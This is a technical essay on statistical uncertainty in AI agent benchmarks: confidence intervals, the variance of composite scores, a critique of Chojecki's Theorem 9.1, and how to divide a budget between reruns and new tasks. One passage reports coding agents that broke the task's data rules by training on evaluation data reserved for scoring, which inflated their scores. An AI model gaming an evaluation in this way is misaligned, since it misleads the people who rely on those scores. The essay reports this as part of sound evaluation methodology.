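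Coverage can also be poor at particular success rates even when the average is good. If an agent with a true success rate of 98% fails just one of ten tasks, the uniform-prior Bayesian interval ends at 97.7%, below the true rate, so coverage is only 82%. In Arawjo's simulation, the worst coverage in any setting was 81% for the uniform-prior interval and 91% for Wilson's. Clopper–Pearson never fell below 95%, but its intervals were on average 10% wider than Wilson's, and making up for that width would take roughly a fifth more tests. Wilson's interval is a sensible default for routine reporting, but where a decision depends on the stated error probability, Clopper–Pearson's guaranteed coverage is worth running the extra tests.

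Comparisons between two models on the same questions are harder. Bowyer and colleagues found that the non-Bayesian methods they tried fell well short of their nominal coverage on small datasets, and they recommend a Bayesian model of the paired results. Arawjo prefers Bonett and Price's 2012 interval, which adjusts the normal formula. Its worst coverage in the simulations was 92%, compared with 89% for the Bayesian method, and it is much faster to compute.

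### Whether distribution-free bounds are too wide

Hoeffding's inequality is distribution-free, meaning it holds for any distribution of scores within the range. For 0/1 scores, this generality makes its intervals wider than necessary. It needs about 540 results to match the width of the Clopper–Pearson interval for 175 successes in 250, and about 65 successes in a row to match the Clopper–Pearson lower limit for 20 successes in 20.

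The binomial calculation doesn't apply to graded scores. For a 0/1 result, the chance of success determines the whole distribution, including the variance, but graded scores with the same average can have very different distributions. Arawjo tested intervals on 14 distributions of scores between 0 and 1, including heavily skewed ones and some with many perfect or zero scores. With 15 results, the bootstrap interval contained the true average 86% of the time and the usual t-interval (a normal interval with a correction for small samples) 88%. In the worst settings, each contained it less than 40% of the time.

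Arawjo recommends a "logit-t" interval instead. The evaluator converts the average to log-odds, ln(X̄/(1 − X̄)), calculates a t-interval on that scale and converts the ends back, which keeps them between 0 and 1. The interval's coverage averaged 95%, with a worst case of 90%.

The simulation is good evidence for distributions like the 14 it tested, but it can't rule out failure on others. Suppose an agent scores between 0.89 and 0.91 on 99% of its runs and 0 on the rest, so that its true average is 0.891. In 50 runs there is a 61% chance that no zero appears. No formula can then detect the zeros from the data, and because the scores are so close together, a t-interval or logit-t interval extends only a few thousandths on either side of 0.90. Such an interval misses the true average, so the method's real coverage is about 39%.

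Hoeffding's interval is still valid here, but it runs from 0.71 to 1. Some of that width is unavoidable. An agent that scored 0 on 7% of its runs would average about 0.84, and it would still have a 2.7% chance of producing no zeros in 50 runs. A valid interval therefore has to extend down to about 0.84. The betting and Gaffke intervals are designed to remove the avoidable width without assuming a particular distribution.

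The other way to get narrower intervals is to add assumptions. NIST argues for explicit statistical models, which can also estimate each question's difficulty and how much each source of variation contributes. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses mixtures of beta distributions to estimate measures such as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, from a small number of trials per task. Its confidence intervals are asymptotic, so like the normal interval they have no guaranteed coverage at a given sample size. Such models can get more information from scarce data, but their error bars can be misleading if the assumptions are wrong.

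### What evaluators report

Most benchmark papers report no uncertainty, so the choice of interval never arises. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Yet 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact match, which generally produces the 0/1 results that Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals require. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the missing statistics do not make every reported difference noise, although many comparisons lack the analysis needed to support strong claims. The review by Bean and colleagues ends too early to show the effect of the advice from Miller and from Bowyer and colleagues.

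Papers on agent benchmarks often omit even the test conditions. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi, 2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described details such as the harness, the model settings and the cost. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older question-and-answer benchmarks averaged 0.66. The audit did not cover error bars, but a reader who doesn't know the harness and settings cannot tell which target quantity an interval refers to.

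Evaluators are increasingly expected to quantify uncertainty. According to Arawjo, proposed guidance from NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute asks them to do so. The author checklist in *ACED-Bench* (2026) asks researchers to explain how they calculated their error bars and warns against symmetric bars that extend into impossible values. Some researchers have adopted better methods, such as the Wilson intervals that *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives for the rate of unsafe responses.

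AI companies' charts are harder to interpret. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026), Arawjo found that when companies show error bars, the bars usually extend one standard error either way, which gives about 68% coverage, and often aren't clearly labeled. The only report Arawjo found with 95% intervals was from METR, an independent evaluator. For 175 successes in 250 trials, a bar of one standard error either way runs from 0.67 to 0.73, and a reader who mistook it for a 95% interval would think the test was about twice as precise as it was.

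## Bounds for composite agent scores

Hoeffding's inequality covers the plain average of the 250 results. Some evaluators want a single score that also reflects how evenly an agent performs and what it costs to run. They compute it from the observed averages with a formula, so the score's error depends on that formula. Theorem 9.1 of Chojecki's *Psychometric Tests for AI Agents and Their Moduli Space* gives a finite-sample bound for such a composite score. Its proof uses only tools from the earlier sections, but it has a gap and yields a much looser bound than necessary.

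### A score that penalizes uneven performance

The score starts from credit. A credit function turns the score of each run into credit, for example by giving full credit to anything above a task's target quality. The evaluator averages the credit within each family, takes a weighted sum over the families, and subtracts two penalties:

Φ = (weighted sum of the families' average credit) − λ · Var − γ · (average cost).

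Var is the variance between families, the average squared distance of the family averages from their mean. The weights on unevenness and cost are λ and γ. Chojecki lets the evaluator choose both weights and does not specify whether to divide by the number of families or by one less when computing the variance. The calculations here divide by the number of families.

Suppose the agent in the running example averages 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50 in its five families. Let credit equal the score, all families have equal weight, λ = 1 and γ = 0. The variance between families is 0.02, so the composite score is 0.70 − 0.02 = 0.68. An agent with 0.70 in every family would score 0.70. With these settings, the composite always lies between 0 and 1, like the plain average.

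When λ is large, an agent's score can fall even though its performance improves. With λ = 5, an agent with 0.60 in four families and 0.80 in the fifth scores 0.61. If it improves to 1.00 in its best family and stays the same elsewhere, its score falls to 0.55, because the penalty for the extra unevenness is larger than the gain in the average. Chojecki's axioms allow this because they require the score to rise with performance only when the unevenness does not grow.

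### Theorem 9.1 and its proof

The theorem concerns Φ̂, the plug-in estimate of this score. The tasks are fixed, so the target quantity is the score that the agent would get on this battery with endless runs. Chojecki assumes independent runs, limited scores and costs, and weights that give no task much more than its equal share. For m tasks with r runs each, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

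|Φ̂ − Φ| ≤ L√(C ln(2/δ) / (rm)) + λK/√r.

L is the most that the credit function can change per unit of score. C and K are constants that may depend on the weights, the number of families, and the limits on scores and resources.

The proof splits the formula into a linear part (credit minus cost) and a dispersion part (the variance penalty), and allows each an error probability of δ/2.

McDiarmid's inequality bounds the error in the linear part. It requires only a limit on how much one result can change the total. One run changes the average credit of its task by at most L/r, and the task carries roughly 1/m of the total weight, so the run changes the linear part by order L/(rm). In the running example, with L = 1 and no cost, the maximum change is 1/250, and the half-width is √(ln(4/δ)/(2 × 250)) = 0.094 for δ = 0.05. This is slightly wider than Hoeffding's 0.086 because we reserve half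 of the error probability for the dispersion part.

For the dispersion part, Chojecki first bounds the error of every family average. Hoeffding's inequality does this for a single family. To cover all of them at once, the proof uses a union bound: the probability that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. With F families of g tasks each, every family average then lies within

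√(ln(4F/δ) / (2rg))

of its true value, except with probability δ/2. For five families of ten tasks, this is 0.245.

The last step bounds the error in the variance between families. If no family average is off by more than some distance, the variance is off by at most the same distance, because all the averages lie between 0 and 1. The dispersion part therefore also has a half-width of 0.245. Adding the two parts gives 0.34, and a second union bound shows that this combined bound holds with 95% probability.

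### Two problems in the dispersion part

The theorem requires a single K that works for every δ, but the half-width in the proof contains ln(4F/δ), which grows as δ shrinks. If there are five families and we omit the number of tasks per family, as the theorem does, K must be at least 1.73 for a 95% bound and 2.23 for a 99.9% bound. An evaluator who used K = 1.73 for a 99.9% bound would get a half-width that the proof does not support. The simplest fix is to include the logarithm in the dispersion term.

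The other problem makes the bound looser, but not wrong. Midway through the proof, Chojecki replaces the number of tasks per family with 1. This is valid because every family has at least one task, but it treats an average over 50 runs as if it came from five. The dispersion half-width rises from 0.245 to 0.774. It also no longer depends on the number of tasks, so it would be the same for a battery of 5,000 tasks in the same five families.

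Even the smaller half-width, 0.245, is useless on this battery. The variance of five numbers between 0 and 1 is at most 0.24, reached when two are 0 and three are 1, so the true and observed variances can never differ by more than 0.24. An exact calculation of the last step for five families lowers the half-width to about 0.18, which is still three quarters of the possible range.

Chojecki supports the theorem with a proof alone and reports no experiments that might have exposed this. Nor does later work fill the gap. Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, restates the framework, mentions concentration inequalities only in outline, and notes that the study involved no datasets. (The framework also includes a claim about batteries that nobody has run, which belongs with the question of how many tasks to test.)

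### Noise makes families look unequal

A better bound has to account for a bias that Chojecki does not isolate in the proof. Suppose an agent's true average is 0.70 in every family. The true variance between families is zero, but the five observed averages will almost always differ, so the observed variance will be above zero. This makes the penalty too large and the composite score too low.

The size of the bias follows from a short calculation. The variance between families equals the mean of the squared family averages minus the square of their overall mean. Let s² be the sampling variance of an observed family average, averaged over the families. Noise raises the expected mean of the squares by s². It also raises the expected square of the overall mean, but only by s²/F, because independent errors partly cancel. The difference gives

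expected observed variance = true variance + (1 − 1/F) s².

If every run succeeds with probability 0.70, then s² = 0.21/50 = 0.0042 and the bias is 0.0034. With λ = 1, the agent's expected score is 0.6966 instead of 0.70. For 0/1 or graded scores, the bias on this battery cannot exceed 0.004.

This bias is small compared with the chance error of a single test, but repeating the test does not average it away. It also depends on how much testing an agent received. With one run per task instead of five, the same agent would have an expected score of 0.683, so a leaderboard that mixed the two designs would favor agents with more runs. An agent that always solves the same seven tasks in each family has no sampling noise and scores exactly 0.70, so the formula has the unintended effect of slightly rewarding consistency.

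The same problem arises in fairness research. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examined six measures of how much a model's performance differs between groups of people, including the variance and the gap between the best and worst groups. In simulations, all six overstated the differences. The gap between best and worst is especially misleading on small tests. For an agent with a true average of 0.70 in each of five families, the observed gap would average about 15 percentage points, even though the true gap is zero.

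Lum and colleagues correct the variance by subtracting an estimate of the noise, a method that Cochran introduced in 1954. On an agent battery, the evaluator can estimate the noise from disagreements among runs of the same task. If the tasks within each family are equally hard, the estimated bias for the agent with family averages from 0.50 to 0.90 is 0.003. The correction lowers its variance from 0.020 to 0.017 and raises its score from 0.680 to 0.683. The correction requires at least two runs per task, because with one run an evaluator cannot tell an inconsistent agent from one that always fails certain tasks.

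The subtraction can produce a negative variance estimate when the families are nearly equal. Lum and colleagues then report zero, which brings back a little of the upward bias.

A plain bootstrap does not solve the problem, because the observed averages already contain sampling error and resampling from them adds more. Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people in 100 groups and calculated nominal 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups. When the groups truly performed equally, none of the 1,000 intervals contained the true value of zero. When performance ranged from 10% to 90% across groups of equal size, coverage was 15.4%. Correcting only for the original sampling error raised coverage to 67.6%, and also correcting for the error added by resampling raised it to 94.9%.

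The problem also affected their conclusions on real data. They trained a model on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and compared the share of high earners it identified in different age and racial groups. The uncorrected intervals for the variance excluded zero, which suggested a real disparity, but the doubly corrected intervals included zero.

With only five families, most of the error in the composite score comes from error in the overall average, so a bootstrap interval for that score would be much less affected. An interval for the unevenness itself would still be unreliable.

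### Credit functions can add a larger bias

The bias from the credit function depends on whether the evaluator calculates credit before or after averaging. Suppose credit rises linearly to 1 at a score of 0.8 and stays at 1 above that. Chojecki's conditions imply this shape because they require a function that never gets steeper and is most sensitive near the target.

For an agent that succeeds on 70% of runs of every task, there are now three possible figures:

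- If the evaluator calculates credit for each 0/1 run and then averages, the expected result is 0.70, because a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0.
- If she knew each task's true average and calculated credit from that, the result would be 0.70/0.80 = 0.875.
- If she averages the five runs of each task and calculates credit from the average, the expected result is 0.833.

The 0.833 understates 0.875 because a task with five successes by luck gets no more credit than one with four, while bad luck lowers a task's credit in full. This bias, about 0.04, is more than ten times the variance penalty's bias. Adding tasks does not reduce it, because each task still has only five runs.

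Theorem 9.1 covers the version that calculates credit for each run, where the plug-in estimate of the linear part is unbiased. But in the estimation procedure later in Chojecki's paper, the evaluator estimates success on each task and then computes the credit, which reads more naturally as the biased version. An evaluator who uses a curved credit function should state which quantity she is estimating.

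### One bound for the whole formula

McDiarmid's inequality applies to the complete score, not just its linear part, so the family averages don't need separate bounds. The only new calculation is how much one run can change the score.

With equal weights and credit equal to the score, one run changes the overall average by at most 1/(rm). It changes the variance between families by at most 2(1 − 1/F)/(rm). The two effects add up when the run belongs to a family that scores near 0 while all the others score near 1, since a success there raises the average and reduces the unevenness. Adding the largest possible bias to McDiarmid's half-width gives a bound on the distance to the true score:

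ε = (1 + 2λ(1 − 1/F)) √(ln(2/δ) / (2rm)) + λ(F − 1)/(4rm).

For the running example with λ = 1, this is 2.6 × 0.086 + 0.004 = 0.227. The main term now shrinks with the total number of runs, as it does for a plain average, and the bias shrinks faster. The same argument gives a valid bound of the form printed in Theorem 9.1, with K = 1/4, if C is allowed to grow with λ.

The table compares 95% half-widths for λ = 1, five equal families and five runs per task.

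| Method | 50 tasks, 250 runs | 500 tasks, 2,500 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 9.1, family size dropped | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Same proof, family size kept | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| McDiarmid on the whole formula | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Plain average without penalty (Hoeffding) | 0.09 | 0.03 |

Because of the penalty, the composite score still needs about 5,000 runs for a half-width of 0.05, compared with 738 for the plain average. Most of the extra runs are needed because the bound must hold even in extreme cases, where the agent fails one family completely and succeeds on the rest. For the agent with family averages from 0.50 to 0.90, a normal approximation gives a half-width of about 0.06, roughly a quarter of the guaranteed 0.227.

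When a decision depends on a guarantee, reporting the plain average and the family averages separately is often better than reporting a composite score. The penalty in this example was 0.02, far smaller than any of the guaranteed half-widths for 250 runs, so the composite score can't reliably show whether the agent's performance is uneven across families. The family averages show where the agent is weak, and their intervals are easy to calculate.

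### Geometric means and the problem of zero

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, defines a second composite score, the AAI-Index (for "Autonomous AI"). It is the weighted geometric mean of scores on ten "axes" of ability, such as planning, memory and tool use, each on a scale from 0 to 1. With equal weights, that is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. A very low score on one axis lowers the index sharply, and a zero on any axis makes the whole index zero, which Chojecki lists among its intended properties.

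That property makes the index very hard to estimate. In a smaller version with five equally weighted axes and 50 runs per axis, an agent with a true success rate of 0.90 on four axes and 0.02 on the fifth has a true index of 0.42. There is a 36% chance that all 50 runs on the fifth axis fail, which gives an observed index of 0. If just one of those runs succeeded, the observed index would be about 0.42.

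McDiarmid's inequality gives no useful bound here. If the other four axes are perfect, one success on the weak axis can raise the index from 0 to 0.46. Allowing each of 250 runs to change the index by that much gives a half-width of 9.8, though the index cannot exceed 1.

Taking logarithms turns the product in the index into a sum, which resembles the averages that concentration inequalities handle. But those inequalities rely on values having a limited range, and the logarithm of a number falls without limit as the number approaches zero and is undefined at zero.

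Chojecki's remedy is clipping, which replaces any axis score below a small floor with the floor itself. Chojecki proves that, with clipping, small changes in an agent's results cause only small changes in the index, provided that each axis score changes smoothly with those results. The limit on the change in the index is inversely proportional to the floor, so it is 100 times larger with a floor of 0.001 than with a floor of 0.1.

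The proof assumes that the AAI-Index already has such a floor. The formula in Chojecki's paper on the scale clips the axis scores at 0, so the result does not apply to the index as defined there. The paper's illustration also contradicts the formula, because it gives an invented agent a self-revision score of 0.00 and an index of 0.40, when the formula would give an index of 0. Chojecki describes the numbers as synthetic and did not evaluate any real agents.

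The choice of floor can largely determine the result. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) recalculated published scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 in ten areas of cognitive ability. The arithmetic mean was 58%. The geometric mean was 16%, with a floor of one in a million replacing GPT-5's only zero, for storing long-term memories. A floor of 1% would raise the geometric mean to about 40%, and a floor of one in a billion would lower it to about 8%. Fourati suggests viewing the floor as the smallest competence that a test can detect. By that standard, one in a million is far too low for a test with 50 runs, which can hardly distinguish a success rate of zero from one of 2%.

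Theorem 9.1 does not cover the geometric index, so Chojecki proposes a bootstrap that resamples tasks within families and seeds within tasks. It fails where the index is most fragile, when the observed score on an axis is zero. If all 50 runs on an axis failed, the interval would run from 0 to 0. The paper on the scale also offers the delta method, which approximates the formula with a straight line around the observed scores. This fails at zero too, because the curve is vertical there and a straight line gives no useful approximation.

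The evaluator can still calculate a guaranteed interval without a floor, because the index never falls when an axis score rises. The first step is to calculate a 99% Clopper–Pearson interval for each of the five axes. By a union bound, all five contain their true values with at least 95% probability. The geometric mean of the five lower limits is then a valid lower limit for the index, and the geometric mean of the upper limits is a valid upper limit. For 45 successes in 50 on four axes and none in 50 on the fifth, the interval runs from 0 to 0.62. It is wide, but it contains the true value of 0.42, which the bootstrap interval misses.

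The method also works for axes that jump at a threshold, such as generality, which Chojecki defines as the share of families in which the agent's average reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.70 and the agent's true average is exactly 0.70 in all five families. True generality is 1, but each family has only a 57% chance of reaching the threshold in 50 runs, so observed generality will average 0.57. Chojecki's stability proof wrongly treats such thresholds as smooth. The evaluator can still bound generality from below by the share of families whose lower limits reach the threshold, and from above by the share whose upper limits do. Other axes, such as the rate at which an agent forgets or its output per dollar, are not success rates, so the evaluator would need a separate valid interval for each before combining them in this way.

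## More runs per task versus more tasks

The bounds for composite scores, like Hoeffding's half-width of 8.6 points for 250 results, apply to the 50 tasks in the battery. A company that wants to know how an agent would handle its own requests needs the population average instead. A fifth run of an old task usually improves that estimate much less than a first run of a new one. The difference depends on how widely the agent's success rate varies from task to task.

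### Splitting the variance

Suppose an agent always solves 30 of the 50 tasks, never solves another 10, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the remaining 10. Its battery average, μ, is 0.70. The within-task variance, W, is the variance of repeated runs of the same task, averaged over the tasks. Repeated runs have a variance of 0.25 on each of the 10 uncertain tasks and zero on the other 40, so W = 0.05. The between-task variance, B, is the variance of the tasks' true averages, which is 0.16. For 0/1 scores, W and B always add up to μ(1 − μ), which is 0.21 here.

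If σᵢ² is the variance of single runs on task i, the average of r independent runs has variance σᵢ²/r. Averaging over m tasks gives a variance of W/(rm). With the tasks fixed, that is the whole variance of the score. If the evaluator also drew the m tasks at random from a large population, the mean of their true averages would change from one draw to the next, with variance B/m. The two errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

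Var(score) = B/m + W/(rm).

Running each task more times reduces only the second term, while adding tasks reduces both. The table gives standard errors in percentage points, assuming the population has the same mix of tasks as the battery.

| Design | Total runs | For the tested tasks | For the task population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, 1 run each | 50 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| 50 tasks, 5 runs each | 250 | 1.4 | 5.8 |
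| 50 tasks, 100 runs each | 5,000 | 0.3 | 5.7 |
| 125 tasks, 2 runs each | 250 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| 250 tasks, 1 run each | 250 | 1.4 | 2.9 |

Five runs on each of 50 tasks give a standard error of 5.8 points for the task population, and even unlimited reruns of those tasks would only reduce it to 5.7. Spreading the same 250 runs over 250 different tasks halves the error to 2.9 points. Single runs on just 62 different tasks would be about as informative about the population as the 250 runs on 50 tasks.

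An evaluator doesn't have to separate B from W to calculate the population standard error. The variation among the observed task averages already reflects both, so she can divide the standard deviation of the 50 averages by √50. For a guaranteed bound, she can apply Hoeffding's inequality to the same 50 averages, which gives a half-width of 19.2 points. Both calculations assume the tasks are independent draws.

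Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise. Wang accepts that accounting for prediction noise alone is enough when only a specific set of questions matters, as in a driving test whose questions are public, but argues that most evaluations are meant to measure a broader ability. Wang therefore calls the published confidence intervals for Terminal-Bench incorrect, because they reflect only variation between runs.

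Two tests with the same average score can differ in how much of their variance comes from repeated runs and how much from differences between tasks. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the agency's February 2026 publication, compares two sets of reasoning questions on which language models averaged roughly 83%. One set has word problems about simple tables, and the other asks whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their success varied more from one table question to another. Extra runs would therefore help less on the table questions.

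### Spending a fixed budget

New tasks usually cost more than new runs, because somebody has to write them and check the grader. If a task costs c_task to create and c_run to run once, the number of runs per task that gives the smallest population error for the money is

r = √((W/B) × (c_task/c_run)).

With W = 0.05 and B = 0.16, five runs per task is best only if a new task costs about 80 times as much as a run, or $160 at $2 per run. A task that takes an expert a day to write costs more than that, so five or more runs can be sensible on a battery built from scratch. If the evaluator already has a large pool of tasks and pays only for runs, she should run as many different tasks as possible before repeating any.

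In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) compared test designs on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. One design asked every question three times. Another used a small pilot to estimate the sources of variance and, based on those estimates, added questions first and then varied the prompt wording. For the same number of model calls, the first design had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the second.

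Messing's method extends the variance formula to any number of sources, dividing each source's variance by the number of times the test samples it. Sometimes the main problem is a source other than runs or tasks, such as the choice of judge. In a safety test where language models judged 141 responses, the choice of judge contributed 43.8% of the variance of the average, and repeated calls less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the original cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

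Evaluators who care only about the tested tasks can reduce the error by giving noisier tasks more runs. In the example above, the ten uncertain tasks cause all the run-to-run variance. An evaluator who knew which tasks those were could give them 21 runs each and the other 40 tasks one run each. With the same total of 250 runs, the standard error for the battery average would fall from 1.4 points to 0.7. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, in which the number of runs is proportional to each task's standard deviation. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) describes a practical version that uses a pilot to predict which tasks are noisy. With budgets of 8 to 64 runs per task, it reduced the variance by 12.8% to 33.6% on average compared with equal allocation. Reallocating runs does not reduce the between-task term.

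Some repetition is necessary even when new tasks are plentiful. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* gives the example of 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If the five results always agreed, one run per task would give the exact score with a fifth of the runs, but an evaluator could not know this without repeating some of the tasks.

### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 attempts on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, enough data to estimate the split for real coding agents. The gaps between best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation of each configuration's ten scores ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Setting the temperature to 0 did not consistently reduce the standard deviation.

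In the scaffold where Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks, its scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Multiplying the variance of those scores by the number of tasks, 500, gives W ≈ 0.06, which leaves about 0.17 for B, close to the values in the running example. If the 500 tasks were a random sample of a larger population, one run would estimate the population average with a standard error of 2.2 points, and rerunning the same tasks could not reduce that below about 1.9 points.

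This estimate of W is rough because it relies on the spread of only ten overall scores. Wang recommends measuring disagreement between runs question by question and averaging the results. In a simulated example with 100 questions and five runs, this method made the variance of the noise estimate about 500 times smaller.

Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs it takes to tell two agents apart. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each agent needs about 9 runs of the whole 500-task benchmark (4,500 attempts) to detect a 2-point gain and 36 runs (18,000 attempts) to detect a 1-point gain. The calculation treats the tasks as fixed, so these runs can show whether one agent is better on this benchmark, but not whether its lead would hold on other tasks.

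Reruns are more useful for comparisons than for a single agent's score, because between-task variance partly cancels when both agents attempt the same tasks. For two agents A and B, the variance of the difference between their scores is

(variance of the true difference across tasks)/m + (W_A + W_B)/(rm).

Suppose both agents have the variances in the running example and their true task averages have a correlation of 0.9. The between-task variance is then 0.032 for the difference between their scores, compared with 0.16 for one agent's score. Going from one run per task to five lowers the standard error of the difference from 5.1 points to 3.2, but lowers the standard error of one agent's score only from 6.5 to 5.8.

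Across many benchmarks, Wang found that prediction noise typically exceeded data noise when models of similar ability were compared on the same questions. When two models trained from the same checkpoint were compared on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from the choice of tasks was only about a sixth of that from single runs, so averaging repeated runs could make the comparison several times more precise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, however, data noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8. An evaluator choosing between two similar agents therefore has good reason to repeat runs, but one who has to estimate how often an agent will succeed on new work should look for more tasks.

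### Fifty-two runs of one task

A team with a single job to automate has m = 1, the extreme case. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave coding agents a working program that predicts which US flights will leave late and told them to improve it. They scored each delivered program on a million flights the agents never saw. The score is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, and the original program scored 0.715.

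Six pairings of a scaffold with a model were each run 52 times under identical settings. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on labeled data reserved for evaluation, and these included the seven highest scores. Excluding those ten runs, the six pairings' average scores ranged from 0.736 to 0.746, a spread of 0.0095. The median standard deviation between identical runs of one pairing was slightly larger, at 0.0107.

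Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that when they compared two scaffold-model pairings that shared a model, using three runs of each, the weaker pairing came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws. They estimate that telling apart the scaffolds they observed would take roughly 39 to 113 runs each. A few runs still helped produce a better program, since keeping the best rule-abiding one out of three raised the median score by 0.0081, almost as much as the whole spread between pairings.

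After 52 runs, the standard error of a pairing's average on flights from 2006 was only about 0.0015. The agents had also used data from 2006 to check their changes, and on a million flights from 2007, the programs' gain over the original was only a third as large. More runs on the 2006 data could not have revealed this, and one task is not enough to estimate how much the agents' performance varies between tasks.

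### A precise score that does not carry over

A program that doesn't look at the task can get an even more precise score. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, studied agents that operate a computer or phone through its screen. They recorded successful runs by a leading model and built a "replay agent", a script of about one megabyte that repeats the recorded clicks and keystrokes without reading the screen.

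On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the script succeeded on 71.1% of tasks and the model it copied, Claude Opus 4.6, on 70.6%. On 96 tasks from MobileWorld, a phone benchmark, the script scored 41.5% and its source, Gemini 3 Pro, 32.7%. Copying works because each task starts from the same state every time, so actions that succeeded once nearly always succeed again.

The script can outscore its source agent because it needs only one recorded success per task. If the agent succeeds on task i with probability pᵢ, the chance that at least one of k recorded runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. The average of this chance over tasks is the agent's pass@k, which D'Oro and colleagues prove is also the script's expected score when the environment is fully deterministic. In the running example, five recorded runs per task would include a success on all 30 of the agent's certain tasks and, on average,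 9.7 of its ten uncertain ones. The script would then score about 0.79, compared with 0.70 for the agent. The script would get the same score on every rerun, so its within-task variance would be zero and a single run would measure its battery average exactly.

D'Oro and colleagues then built DigiWorld, a set of 15 phone apps in which the stored data, the visual theme, the starting screen and details such as the amount of a payment can all vary. On DigiWorld, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 45.7% and its replay script scored 6.9%. The script succeeded mainly at simple navigation, such as logging out, where the right button is always in the same place. The experiment shows that a high score on a fixed environment can't distinguish an agent that reads the screen from one that has only stored the answers, though it doesn't show that the models themselves had memorized OSWorld or MobileWorld.

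Reruns are especially uninformative on DigiWorld because results rarely change from run to run. Every run failed in about 68% of the tested configurations, and every run succeeded in about 32%. D'Oro and colleagues used the DigiWorld results to simulate tests with known true scores. The design had 15 apps, eight task templates per app, 27 configurations per template and three runs of each, according to AI Engineer's write-up of D'Oro's talk, *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026). Nominal 95% bootstrap intervals that resampled only the runs contained the true score 17% of the time. Resampling configurations as well raised coverage to 56%, and also resampling task templates raised it to 95%. All of these intervals treat the 15 apps as fixed, so they don't cover performance on other apps.

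### Can enough batteries certify performance on all of them?

In the paper that contains Theorem 9.1, Chojecki proposes a way to draw conclusions about untested tasks without treating the tested ones as a random sample. Chojecki argues that the details of individual tests matter little if an evaluator uses enough of them, and compares this to students preparing for a mathematics olympiad by solving past problems. The paper claims that strong results on a sufficiently dense panel of batteries would mathematically guarantee the agent's performance on every other possible test, to within an error that shrinks as the panel gets denser.

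The argument assumes smoothness and density. Smoothness means that if two batteries are a distance d apart, the agent's scores on them differ by at most L × d, for some fixed number L. Density means that every possible battery lies within a distance δ of one in the panel. An agent that scores at least s on every panel battery must then score at least s − Lδ on every possible battery. With L = 1 and δ = 0.05, for example, scoring at least 0.80 on every panel battery would guarantee at least 0.75 on every possible one.

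The reasoning is valid, but Chojecki's definition of distance makes it circular. The distance between two batteries combines the differences in the agent's score distributions, the passing thresholds, and resource use. Suppose an evaluator has tested the replay script on one battery and wants to predict its performance on the same tasks with a new visual theme. The thresholds and resources are unchanged, so the distance depends on how the script scores on the new battery. Finding those scores requires running the test that the certificate was meant to replace.

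Chojecki cites Theorem 6.12 in support, but it proves only that if two smooth scoring rules agree on a dense collection of simple cases, they agree on all cases. A finite-precision catalog of cases can therefore determine a scoring rule, but it doesn't allow an evaluator to infer an agent's results on tasks the agent has never attempted.

An evaluator could avoid the circularity by using only the batteries' content to measure the distance between them. Smoothness would then be a claim about how agents behave, and the available evidence suggests that their performance can change steeply. When D'Oro and colleagues changed one feature of DigiWorld at a time, success rates shifted by 0.09 to 0.21 on average, depending on the feature and the model. Chojecki assumes that a suitable L exists but does not estimate it for any agent. Scores with pass marks, such as the share of families above a threshold,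 violate the smoothness assumption because they jump when a family crosses the threshold.

Density is even harder to achieve. Each task in a 50-task battery has a passing threshold that can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Covering one threshold to within 0.1 takes five values (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9). To cover the thresholds alone, the panel needs a battery for every combination of these values across the 50 tasks, which is 5⁵⁰, or about 9 × 10³⁴, batteries. Testing them at a billion per second would take about 200 million times the age of the universe.

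That panel would still be too sparse, because Chojecki's distance adds up the differences between thresholds. If each threshold has a weight of 1, two batteries whose fifty thresholds each differ by 0.1 are a distance of 5 apart. With L = 1, the certificate would then allow the score to drop by 5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Bringing the total distance down to 0.1 would take at least 10⁹⁹ batteries, however the evaluator arranged them.

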